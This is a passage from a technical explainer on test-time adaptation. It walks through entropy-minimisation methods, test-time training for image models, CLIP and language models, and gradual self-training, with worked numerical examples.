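3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c, and average it over the batch.
4. Take one gradient step that lowers this average: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β.
5. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

Entropy is 0 if a prediction puts all its probability on one class. It is highest if all classes are equally likely, when it equals the logarithm of the number of classes. The gradient step comes after the predictions, so it affects only later batches. Improving the current predictions would require running the batch through the network again.

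Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted photographs from 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and stronger corruption produced higher entropy. However, lowering a prediction's entropy does not guarantee that it will be correct. In the same tests, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was only 0.22.

Restricting updates to γ and β matters because the model's parameters are all that remains of the source data, and a noisy objective could damage them. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update all parameters, it never improved on the frozen model. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but accuracy then declined.

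On ImageNet-C, Tent reached an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new normalisation statistics alone. Its gradient steps do more than refine the normalisation. New statistics moved the features of noisy pictures closer to those of clean ones, whereas Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a model that Wang and colleagues had adapted using the true labels.

### One entropy step, worked out

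Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for frog, 0.3 for toad and 0.1 for lizard. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.898

Researchers call the class scores behind these probabilities *logits*. If z_j is the logit of class j, raising it changes p_j at the rate p_j(1 − p_j) and every other p_i at the rate −p_i p_j. Putting these rates into the derivative of the entropy gives

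∂H/∂z_j = −p_j (ln p_j + H)

A step with learning rate 1, taken directly on the logits, subtracts this gradient from each of them:

| Class | Probability before | Gradient on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.60 | −0.232 | 0.68 |
| Toad | 0.30 | +0.092 | 0.24 |
| Lizard | 0.10 | +0.140 | 0.08 |

The entropy falls to about 0.81. The calculation contains no label, so the step is the same whether the animal is a frog or a toad. If it is a frog, the usual loss also falls, from 0.51 to 0.39, but if it is a toad, the loss rises from 1.20 to 1.41.

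Under this formula, the logit of class j rises if ln p_j is greater than −H, which here means a probability above 0.41. Since −H is the average of the log probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, the largest log probability is never below it. The leading logit therefore rises unless all the probability is split equally among the leading classes. Training on the pseudo-label "frog" would move the logits in the same directions, with gradients of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

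Tent cannot change the logits of one image separately, because all images share the same γ and β. If the model classifies most of a batch correctly, the update that makes it more confident on those images may also move the features of a misclassified image to the correct side of the decision boundary. The same mechanism can spread errors when most of the batch is misclassified.

Two experiments with digits fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model trained on photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, which reduced its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. A model trained on handwritten digits was already wrong on 71.3% of the house numbers before adaptation, and Tent raised its error to 79.8%.

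Sharing parameters also explains why Tent needs batches. With a single image, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to give all the probability to the class that is already most probable. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on one noisy photograph at a time, and accuracy fell from 2.2% to 0.1%. When they computed each update from a sliding window of 32 images, accuracy rose to 28.1%. A batch makes this solution harder to reach but does not rule it out, because a model that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence also has zero entropy.

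### EATA: choosing which images to learn from

Niu and colleagues found that the most uncertain images can make Tent worse. Their method, EATA, leaves these out of the gradient step but still outputs a prediction for them. It uses only images with an entropy below

E₀ = 0.4 × ln(number of classes)

With three classes, the threshold is about 0.44, so EATA would skip the photograph in the example. A prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39 and would pass even if it were wrong, because the filter measures only confidence. Images that pass get a weight of exp(E₀ − H), so more confident predictions count more. SAR, a later method designed to prevent collapse, also uses this filter, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*.

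EATA also skips images that would teach the model little that is new. It keeps a running average of the predictions it has learned from and computes the cosine similarity between each new prediction and this average. The similarity is 1 if the two give the classes probabilities in the same proportions, and 0 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. If the similarity is too high, EATA skips the image.

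On 50,000 images with severe noise, the entropy filter cut the number used for gradient steps to 26,694 and lowered the error from 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the redundancy filter left 19,121 images and an error of 65.0%. Running time fell much less, partly because the software ran the selected images through the network a second time to compute their gradients. In a similar test, EATA took 102 seconds and Tent took 113.

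EATA also addresses *forgetting*, the loss of accuracy on source-like data while a model adapts to something else. It adds a penalty to the entropy loss:

penalty = b × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,source)²

Here θ_i is one of the scale or shift parameters, θ_i,source is its value before adaptation, and b sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how sensitive the original model's loss is to that parameter. If F_i is 4 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, the penalty for moving the first is 400 times the penalty for moving the second by the same amount.

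Computing F_i normally requires labels, but Niu and colleagues use pseudo-labels on a small set of unlabelled images that resemble the source data. They used 2,000 images and found that 300 were enough. The operator therefore needs some source-like inputs, but not the original training set.

These filters depend heavily on their settings. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared new normalisation statistics alone, Tent and EATA on corrupted photographs from ten classes. Their version of EATA differed from new statistics alone by an average of 0.09 percentage points, and they concluded that its filtering can make the gradient steps almost ineffective.

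However, the 2026 study used a cosine limit of 0.05. Niu and colleagues had used that value for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but 0.4 for ten classes. If the running average is spread evenly over ten classes, every possible prediction has a cosine of at least 1/√10, or about 0.32, with it. A limit of 0.05 would then reject nearly every image after the first batch. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is about 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. In the ten-class experiments by Niu and colleagues, EATA used about 8,150 of every 10,000 images and had a slightly lower error than Tent, 19.7% against 20.2%. EATA's near-inactivity in the 2026 study therefore probably comes from the cosine limit and is weak evidence of how EATA performs with its original settings.

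### SHOT: retraining the features

Tent leaves nearly all of the network unchanged and updates the rest as data arrive. SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) introduced in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, changes much more of the network but needs a set of target data in advance. It freezes the final classifier and retrains the part of the network that computes the features, so that target features fit the old classifier. SHOT is source-free, meaning that its user receives only the trained model and not the source data. For one benchmark, the model takes up 173 megabytes, compared with 7.9 gigabytes for the source data.

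SHOT's loss lowers the entropy of each prediction and raises the entropy of the average prediction over the target data. Suppose the only classes are dog and cat. If the model confidently calls every animal a dog, each prediction has zero entropy, but so does the average. If it confidently calls half of them dogs and half cats, the individual entropies are still zero, but the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. The loss is lower in the second case, so the model can't minimise it by assigning everything to one class. However, the loss also favours equal class frequencies. If 75% of the target animals are cats, the average of the correct predictions has an entropy of only 0.56, so this part of the loss pushes the model to predict too many dogs.

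Liang and colleagues add pseudo-labels because minimising entropy could turn a prediction such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) into full confidence in the wrong class. SHOT computes a centre for each class by averaging the features of all target images, weighted by their predicted probability for that class. Each image then takes the label of its nearest centre. SHOT recomputes the centres from these labels and assigns the images once more. An image that the classifier narrowly assigns to the first class can thus be relabelled as the second if its features are closest to that class's centre. This works only if most images near each centre belong to that class.

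### T3A: moving the class prototypes

T3A, described in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021), does not use gradients. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, which works as a template for the features of that class. T3A replaces each template with a *prototype*, an average of the original template and the features of test images pseudo-labelled as that class. It assigns a new image to the class whose prototype best matches the image's features.

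Suppose each input has a single numerical feature. The original templates are 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, and the boundary is halfway between them, at 2. Values in the target data are all somewhat higher. The classifier correctly labels a cat with the value 1 and a dog with the value 5. The templates then move to 0.5 and 4.5, and the boundary moves to 2.5. A later cat with the value 2.3 is now classified correctly, whereas the original boundary would have classified it as a dog.

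T3A changes only the prototypes, so it is fast and works with any kind of normalisation. However, *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) notes that it needs some test images before the prototypes become useful. If T3A labels early images of cats as "dog", they pull the dog prototype towards the cats. If the features of cats and dogs overlap completely after the shift, no position of the prototypes will separate them.

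### LAME: correcting only the outputs

LAME leaves all parameters alone and corrects the predictions for one batch at a time. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, after finding that batches from a single class can make Tent push its decision boundary past the other classes. LAME assumes that images with similar features usually belong to the same class. It looks for corrected probabilities that stay close to the original ones and agree between similar images, by repeating the update

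z_ik ∝ q_ik × exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk)

Here q_ik is the original probability of class k for image i, z_ik is the corrected probability, and w_ij increases with the similarity between images i and j. The symbol ∝ means that LAME rescales the results so that each image's probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.45 for dog and 0.55 for cat, and two neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the image and probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The new value for dog is 0.45 × exp(0.9), or about 1.11, and for cat it is 0.55 × exp(0.1), or about 0.61. After rescaling, the probability of dog is 0.65. LAME repeats this update for all images together until the probabilities stop changing. If the neighbours' predictions were wrong, the same calculation would spread their error to the image.

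LAME works best on streams where successive images are related, such as video frames, which is where Tent has trouble. On these streams it improved accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on average over the frozen model. On shuffled images with balanced classes it did not help, and at worst lowered accuracy by about half a point. LAME carries nothing over between batches, so a bad batch cannot damage later predictions. It also uses about half the time and memory of Tent, because it computes no gradients and runs each batch through the network only once.

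No single design covers every case. When a car drives into fog, re-estimating the normalisation statistics could correct the fog's effect on the features, but consecutive frames show the same few objects, which distorts the estimate. LAME can make use of the repeated objects but doesn't correct the features. Boudiaf and colleagues suggest combining changes to the model with corrections to its output.

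### Comparing the designs

A newer paper, *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), argues for probabilistic methods because they allow model averaging and estimates of uncertainty. Model averaging combines the predictions of several plausible versions of a model. Suppose three equally plausible versions give the label "frog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, as in the entropy example, but their disagreement reveals uncertainty about the model itself, which a single prediction of 0.6 would not. The average depends on the assumptions used to decide which versions are plausible.

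| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics | Mean and variance in each batch-normalisation layer | Batch normalisation and a varied batch | The images share one shift, which mainly rescales the channels |
| Tent | These statistics, plus scales and shifts | Varied batches and gradient steps | Most confident predictions are right |
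| EATA | The same as Tent | Varied batches, suitable thresholds and some source-like images | Low entropy identifies useful images |
| SHOT | The part of the network that computes features | A stock of target data and repeated training | Classes form groups and are about equally common |
| T3A | The class prototypes in the last layer | Several test images, but no gradients | Features still separate the classes, and most pseudo-labels are right |
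| LAME | The output probabilities | A batch with related images, but no gradients | Images with similar features share a class |
| *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* | Predictions, through model averaging | Unlabelled data as they arrive and a probability model | The probability model describes the situation well enough |

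## Training on each input before answering: from images to language models

Methods such as Tent train a model on its own predictions, which can reinforce confident mistakes. *Test-time training* avoids this by adding a second, *self-supervised* task, one whose correct answer comes from the input itself. For example, a program can rotate a photograph by 180 degrees and train the model to predict the rotation, without knowing what the photograph shows. The model takes a few gradient steps on this task before performing its main task.

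### Predicting the rotation of a photograph

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a network with one shared part and two branches. The shared part, or *encoder*, computes features. The main branch uses them to name the object, and the other branch uses them to predict whether the rotation was 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Before release, the developers train all three parts on source images by minimising the sum of two losses:

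L_main(x, y; θ_e, θ_m) + L_rot(x; θ_e, θ_r)

Here θ_e, θ_m and θ_r are the parameters of the encoder, the main branch and the rotation branch. After release the label y is missing, but the rotation loss needs only the image x. For each new image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, and rotate them.
2. Take ten gradient steps on θ_e that lower the rotation loss.
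3. Name the object, using the new θ_e and the old θ_m.
4. Restore the original θ_e before the next image.

An online version takes one gradient step per image and keeps the updated weights for the next image, so it builds on what it learned from earlier ones. Both versions use group normalisation, because batch statistics from copies of a single image would be unreliable.

Some of the benefit comes from including the extra task in the original training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network had an error rate of 8.9%, and a network trained on both tasks and then frozen had 8.1%. The frozen two-task network is therefore the right baseline for judging adaptation. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers collected by the same procedure, the error rate was 17.4% for the ordinary network, 16.7% for the frozen two-task network, and 15.9% with test-time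 training, so nearly half of the total improvement required no adaptation.

The gains were much larger on severely corrupted images, where the online version's error was often more than 10 percentage points lower than the frozen two-task network's. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000 images.

Sun and colleagues also compared the online version with a domain-adaptation method that had access to all the unlabelled test images in advance. The online version did better on 13 of 15 corruptions. They attribute this to the other method needing features that suit both source and target images, whereas the online version's features no longer have to suit the source images.

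### When the second task helps the first

Test-time training can work only if steps that improve the self-supervised task also improve the main one. Suppose the encoder has a single parameter a, currently 1. The main branch predicts 2a, and the self-supervised branch predicts a. The target for the self-supervised branch is 1.5, so the branch's prediction of 1 is too low. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is −0.5, and a step with learning rate 0.4 raises a to 1.2.

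The main prediction then rises from 2 to 2.4. This changes the main loss from 0.5 to 0.18 if the correct main answer is 3, but to 0.98 if it is 1.

The two cases differ in the gradient of the main loss, which is −2 in the first and +2 in the second. It has the same sign as the self-supervised gradient only in the first case. With many shared parameters, the corresponding measure is the *inner product* of the two gradients, found by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding up the results. Sun and colleagues prove that for smooth, convex losses with bounded gradients, a small enough step on the second task lowers the main loss whenever this inner product is positive. A larger step can overshoot. In the first case, a learning rate of 3 would raise the main prediction from 2 to 5, which is further from 3 than the original prediction was.

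The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Sun and colleagues therefore measured the inner product on 75 corrupted test sets. Its correlation with the improvement in accuracy was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. However, operators without labels cannot compute the inner product, because the gradient of the main loss depends on the correct label, just as they cannot compute λ in the bound on target error.

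A useful second task must be neither trivial nor impossible, and predicting rotation is sometimes one or the other. When Sun and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on video frames, standard test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% and on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Most of the airplane frames they inspected had black margins on two sides, so the model could predict the rotation without recognising the airplane. In other frames, an airplane against an empty sky looked plausible at any angle.

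### Filling in hidden parts of a picture

Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, replaced rotation prediction with a task that suits more kinds of pictures. A *masked autoencoder* divides a picture into patches, hides 75% of them at random and predicts the hidden pixels from the rest. This works even when a picture's rotation is hard to guess, as with a frog seen from above. Test-time training with this task raised accuracy on such classes, where rotation prediction had lowered it.

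The model starts with an encoder that other researchers had trained to reconstruct images, and only a recognition branch is trained on top of it. Training the encoder for recognition as well would have given better features at first, but the reconstruction steps at test time would then have damaged the features the recognition branch relied on. For each test image, the model takes 20 gradient steps with different random masks, gives its answer, and returns to its original parameters.

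Test-time training raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, at the highest severity, from 32.1% for the frozen model to 43.3%. The fully fine-tuned encoder, also frozen during use, averaged 34.4%, so the gain over the best frozen model was about 9 points rather than 11. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, test-time training raised accuracy from 31.3% to 38.9%.

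Gains were smaller when the data changed naturally over time. Gandelsman and colleagues sorted more than a century of American yearbook portraits by date and split them into four parts. They trained gender classifiers on earlier parts and tested them on the last. Test-time training raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

Gandelsman and colleagues object that the gradient condition only replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, a task whose gradients happen to agree with those of the main task. They offer an explanation based on the trade-off between bias and variance. In their simplified model, the label depends on the direction in which the inputs vary most, and a corruption rotates that direction. The model estimates the new direction from a blend of old and new data:

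M(α) = (1 − α) Σ + α x xᵀ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the source inputs, which describes how they vary together, and x is the test input. With α = 0, the model is frozen and its estimate is biased towards the source. With α = 1, the estimate relies entirely on x, so it is unbiased but very noisy. Some value of α above 0 provably gives a lower average error than α = 0.

The proof covers linear models and a restricted kind of corruption, and it does not show which α to use. In a neural network, taking a limited number of steps from the trained parameters has a similar effect to choosing a moderate α. With one common optimiser, too many steps lowered accuracy, and without labels nobody would know when to stop. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore used plain gradient descent with momentum, with which accuracy was still improving after 20 steps. These steps make the model slower than a frozen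 one.

### Prompts, caches and prototypes for CLIP

CLIP is a *vision-language model* trained on pictures and their captions. One encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text such as "a photo of a dog". To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one text per class and picks the class whose text is most similar. It can therefore sort pictures into classes without a classifier trained for them, and changing the texts alone changes the classifier.

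*Test-time prompt tuning* (TPT), a method from 2022, makes part of this text adjustable. It creates altered views of a test picture, for example by cropping it, and tunes the text so that CLIP's predictions for the views agree. One way to do this is to minimize the entropy of the average prediction. If CLIP gives dog a probability of 0.9 for one view and 0.1 for another, with the rest on cat, the average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. If it gives dog 0.9 for both views, the entropy is 0.33. SHOT instead raises the entropy of its average prediction, which covers many pictures. Views of one picture should all belong to the same class, although the predictions can agree on the wrong one.

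Prompt tuning computes gradients for every picture. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TPT needs 20 gigabytes of memory for a single image. Many later methods avoid gradients by storing the features of earlier test pictures in a *cache*. TDA, for instance, keeps confident examples for each class and compares new pictures with them. A nearly empty cache is of little use. On photographs of pet breeds, cache methods overtook the frozen model only after more than 1,000 pictures.

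Huang and colleagues replace the cache with one running average per class, a prototype like those of T3A. Each new picture moves the prototype of class j by a fraction

β_j = 1 − exp(−s_j / h)

of the distance to its own features. Here s_j is the probability that CLIP gives to the class, and h controls the speed. With h = 10, a probability of 0.8 moves the prototype 7.7% of the way and a probability of 0.1 moves it 1.0%. T3A puts each picture in a single class, but here an uncertain picture contributes a little to several prototypes. The method then blends the prototypes with CLIP's original text features, which limits how far they can drift, and adds the resulting prediction to that of the frozen model.

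This raised average accuracy over ten datasets from 65.64% for frozen CLIP to 69.38%, while TDA reached 67.97%. On ImageNet, the method ran at 92% of frozen CLIP's speed, and TDA ran at about half of it. Another method, DPE, was slightly more accurate at 69.40%, but it has to compute gradients. TPT averaged 65.10%, below the frozen model, although Huang and colleagues copied this figure from earlier work instead of running TPT themselves.

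The gain averaged 3.7 points but varied widely across the ten datasets. More than a third of the total improvement came from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 47.69% to 61.57%. The mean gain on the other nine datasets was 2.6 points. On everyday objects, where CLIP was already 94.12% accurate, the gain was 0.7 points. The largest gain came on pictures unlike ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the method corrects for a shift.

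### Language models: adding text without changing parameters

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it, so its users can adapt it just by adding text. For example, a heart clinic could put its list of abbreviations before every question, which would make the model more likely to read "MS" as mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, than as multiple sclerosis.

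*Retrieval-augmented generation* automates this by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to each question and adding them to the input. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* that the result depends heavily on the quality of the retrieved passages and that the search adds a delay. But the parameters stay as they were when the developers tested the model and its safety behaviour, and the effect ends when the added text is removed.

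### Lowering the loss on unlabelled text

A language model can also train on the questions it receives. Ordinary text is its own label, since every token is the correct answer to the task of predicting what comes next. Hu and colleagues use this to lower the model's *perplexity* on the questions:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t)

T is the number of tokens, and p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t before seeing it. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

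The TLM method trains only on questions with a perplexity above about 20, and gives higher weights to the more surprising ones. EATA discards images the model is uncertain about because it learns from the model's own predictions. TLM can use surprising questions because it learns from their words, which don't depend on the model's predictions.

TLM leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additions to them, a technique called *low-rank adaptation* or LoRA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the addition can be the product of two tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Hu and colleagues trained a model on questions from specialist subjects and then tested it on school mathematics. The model kept more of its earlier ability when they used LoRA than when they updated every parameter.

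Predicting a question better does not necessarily lead to a better answer. To a first approximation, one gradient step on the question changes the log probability of the correct answer by the learning rate times the inner product of two gradients, one for the question and one for the answer. Hu and colleagues computed this product for 400 batches of 50 questions with known answers, and it was non-negative in 98.75% of the batches. The average for a batch can be positive even if the product is negative for some of its questions.

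In the main experiments, the model trained on the test questions before it was scored. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the ROUGE-Lsum score rose from 0.245 to 0.321 in geography and from 0.127 to 0.237 in medicine. ROUGE-Lsum measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so part of the gain may reflect a closer match in style. Tent lowered the same two scores to 0.078 and 0.011. Hu and colleagues attribute these drops to entropy minimisation, which ignores how each token depends on the ones before it.

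An online version, which updated the model once every 100 questions, gained less, scoring 0.279 in geography and only 0.134 in medicine. Llama2-13B improved by 16% in finance, from 0.238 to 0.276, so the abstract's claim of at least 20% improvement on specialist subjects is too strong. The main comparisons include the frozen model and three adaptation methods but not retrieval, so they don't show whether a clinic would do better by training on its questions or by adding relevant text to the input.

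Other methods train on text related to the question. One by Hardt and Sun, described by Hu and colleagues, retrieves similar passages from a large collection and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, by Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), applied the idea to grid puzzles that show a few solved examples before the question. The model trains on variants of the puzzle, made by holding out one solved example as a practice question or by rotating and recolouring the grids. Because the solved examples include correct answers, this method has real labels for a closely related task.

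### Rewarding the majority answer

Most questions do not come with solved examples. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's most common answer instead. It is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the outputs with higher rewards. For each unlabelled question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that reach this answer get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and the model trains on 32 of them. The model goes through the same questions repeatedly, 80 times for the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

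These are the average percentages of correct answers before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500, competition mathematics | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

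Gains of this size are surprising because the pseudo-labels were often wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, the vote initially picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers varied widely, so even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

The 92% figure makes this explanation look stronger than it is. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and ten solutions give 5, 5, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The vote picks 5, and seven of the ten rewards are correct. But the training algorithm compares each reward with the average, which is 0.2. It therefore makes 5 more likely and every other answer less likely, including 7. Improvement on such a question probably has to come from what the model learns on other questions, where the vote is right.

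*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the vote. A small sample of solutions may, by chance, not reflect the model's usual answer, and the usual answer may itself be wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, increasing the number of solutions from three to 65 raises the vote's accuracy from about 65% to about 95%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in solutions lowers the vote's accuracy from about 35% to about 5%.

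More samples therefore help only when the model already tends to be right, and a 60–40 split looks the same whether the model tends to be right or wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally cannot be detected without outside information. Their method deals with chance errors by updating the model more cautiously when the vote is divided. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

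Several other variants change how the pseudo-label is chosen. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to solutions whose individual steps the model was confident about, and reports relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC, another mathematics competition. A relative gain of 13.1% would raise an accuracy of 20% to 22.6%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also uses negative labels, which mark answers to avoid.

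Confidence and consensus both still come from the model. If a wrong answer is common among the model's answers, each round of training can increase its share of the vote, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. The paper's remedy is to check solutions with an external tool, which adds outside information that voting lacks. For a sum, the tool could be a program that does the calculation.

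### Telling adaptation from extra computation

A higher score after training on test inputs does not prove that the model has adapted to a distribution shift. It has also used more computing time, and it may have become better at a broad type of task. Three comparisons can help to separate these explanations:

| Comparison | Expected if the model adapts to a shift | Expected otherwise |
|---|---|---|
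| Apply the same updates to source data and target data | A much larger gain on target data | Similar gains, if the updates improve the model generally |
| Train on inputs from a different distribution, then test on the target | Little or no gain | A similar gain, if the updates improve the model generally |
| Give the frozen model the same extra computing time | The adapted model stays ahead | The gap closes, if computing time explains the gain |

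Standard test-time training lowered the error of Sun and colleagues' two-task network by only 0.2 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, while the online version often lowered it by more than 10 points on corrupted ones. Extra computation is unlikely to explain CLIP's gains, since the prototype method is nearly as fast as the frozen model.

The results for TTRL are different. Its closest equivalent to the third comparison is a vote by the original model, which uses extra computation without changing any parameters. On AMC, a single solution from a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was correct over 20 percentage points more often than a vote among 16 solutions from the original. TTRL used far more computation than the vote, since 80 rounds of 64 solutions come to 5,120 per AIME question. But extra voting alone probably cannot explain the gain, because a larger vote would only make the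 original model's most common answer more likely to win.

The second comparison suggests that most of this gain is not adaptation to a shift either. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time, it also improved substantially on the others, which they take as evidence against overfitting. This also means that the model learned something useful for many problems, not just the peculiarities of the target questions.

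Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have learned partly how to present an answer. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. A mathematics model that fails three-quarters of the easiest problems may be writing overlong or badly formatted solutions to problems it can already solve. Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper also cites earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, which would be hard to explain if the rewards had to teach new mathematics.

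TTRL comes closest to testing a change of subject when it uses mathematics models on GPQA's science questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.4.

The evidence for TLM is mixed. Its gains in medicine and geography could come from adapting to specialist language. But it also raised Llama3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.6% to 91.0%, and those problems differ less obviously from the model's training data. To measure how much of the gain depends on the subject, one could train one copy of the model on medical questions and another on the same number of geography questions, then test both on medicine.

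## Following a distribution that changes in small steps

The methods described so far adapt a model to the data it currently receives and ignore how those data came to differ from the source. When the shift is gradual, unlabelled inputs from the periods in between contain information that the newest inputs lack, and *gradual self-training* uses them. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved the first useful upper bound on the method's error and showed that it can succeed where adapting directly to the target fails completely.

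### Why small steps can succeed where one jump fails

The procedure starts with a model trained on labelled source data and repeats three steps for each later period:

1. Give every new input a pseudo-label, using the current model.
2. Train a model on these pseudo-labels, with regularisation (a restriction on the model that here keeps its decision boundary away from the data).
3. Take this model as the current one for the next period.

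In a simple example, two small clusters of points start on opposite sides of a circle, red on the right and blue on the left. The source classifier separates them with a vertical line through the centre. In each period, both clusters move 30 degrees anticlockwise around the circle.

After four periods the clusters have turned 120 degrees. Red is now left of the vertical line and blue is right of it, so the frozen model gets every point wrong. Self-training on the newest data alone does not help, because the initial pseudo-labels are all wrong and retraining on them produces a line that separates the clusters perfectly but with the colours swapped.

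Gradual self-training starts with the data from the first period. After a turn of 30 degrees, the red cluster is still to the right of the vertical line, so all the pseudo-labels are correct. Retraining then turns the line 30 degrees too, placing it midway between the clusters in their new positions. The same thing happens at each later turn, so the classifier still labels every point correctly after the fourth turn.

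After six periods, the clusters have changed places, so the inputs look the same as in the source but every label is reversed. Nobody could detect this concept shift by comparing the source inputs with the newest ones, and the λ in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues would be 1. The inputs from the periods in between do reveal the shift if they arrive often enough. If the model received data only after every fourth turn, its first pseudo-labels would already be wrong.

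Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which a frozen model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0% after the data change in two small steps. Self-training directly on the final data leaves accuracy at 0%. One of the two input coordinates predicts the class correctly throughout, but the source classifier happens to rely on the other.

Regularisation is essential in the second step. The current model already predicts all of its own pseudo-labels, so without regularisation, moving the boundary gains nothing. The pseudo-labels must also be hard, meaning that each names a single class. If the model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the training target is also 0.8, training does not change the model.

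### How small a step must be

The theory covers linear classifiers, which compute a score w·x + b for an input x and choose the class by the sign of the score. Regularisation limits the length of the weight vector w to at most some number R. Training uses the *ramp loss*, which is 1 if the score has the wrong sign. If the sign is correct, the loss falls from 1 to 0 as the size of the score grows from 0 to 1, and it stays at 0 for larger scores. A point can therefore have zero loss only if its distance from the boundary is at least 1/R. This distance is the *margin*.

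Let ρ be the furthest that any example moves from one period to the next. The condition for a safe step is

ρ < 1/R

If the circle has a radius of 1 and the clusters are very small, the margin is about 1. A turn of 30 degrees moves each point by about 0.52, which meets the condition, and a turn of 120 degrees moves it by 1.73, which does not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a turn of 75 degrees moves each point by 1.22, but the old line would still classify all of them correctly.

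Kumar and colleagues also assume that the class frequencies stay the same. They then prove that, with high probability, one step of self-training gives

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × old loss + α\* + sampling term

Here α\* is the lowest loss that any permitted linear classifier could achieve on the new data. The sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples.

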